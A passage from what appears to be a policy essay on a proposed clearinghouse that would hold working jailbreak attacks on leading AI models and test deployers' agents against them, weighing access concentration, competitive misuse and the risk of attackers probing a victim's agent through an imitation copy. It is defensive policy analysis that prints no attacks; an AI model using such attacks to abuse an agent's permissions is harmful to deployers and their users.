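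The last objection is that a clearinghouse concentrates access. It would hold working attacks on all the leading models in one place, which would make it a target for thieves and spies. It would also decide who counts as affected. Large developers are easy to identify and would always be included, as they were for Project Glasswing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share information about jailbreaks, and a clearinghouse that served mainly the same companies would add little for anyone else. A company that sells filters to small businesses might have a better claim to early access than some developers, but it could use that access to outsell its rivals.

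The clearinghouse could instead keep the strings and test agents for anyone who asked. A small deployer would upload a copy of its agent, and the clearinghouse would run the attacks on its own machines and report which permissions the attacks had abused. The deployer could not log the attacks, because they would never pass through its systems. The underlying model's developer could still log them unless it had agreed not to. The clearinghouse would also have to limit how often someone could test, since an attacker could upload an imitation of a victim's agent and use the reports to find weaknesses in the victim's agent.
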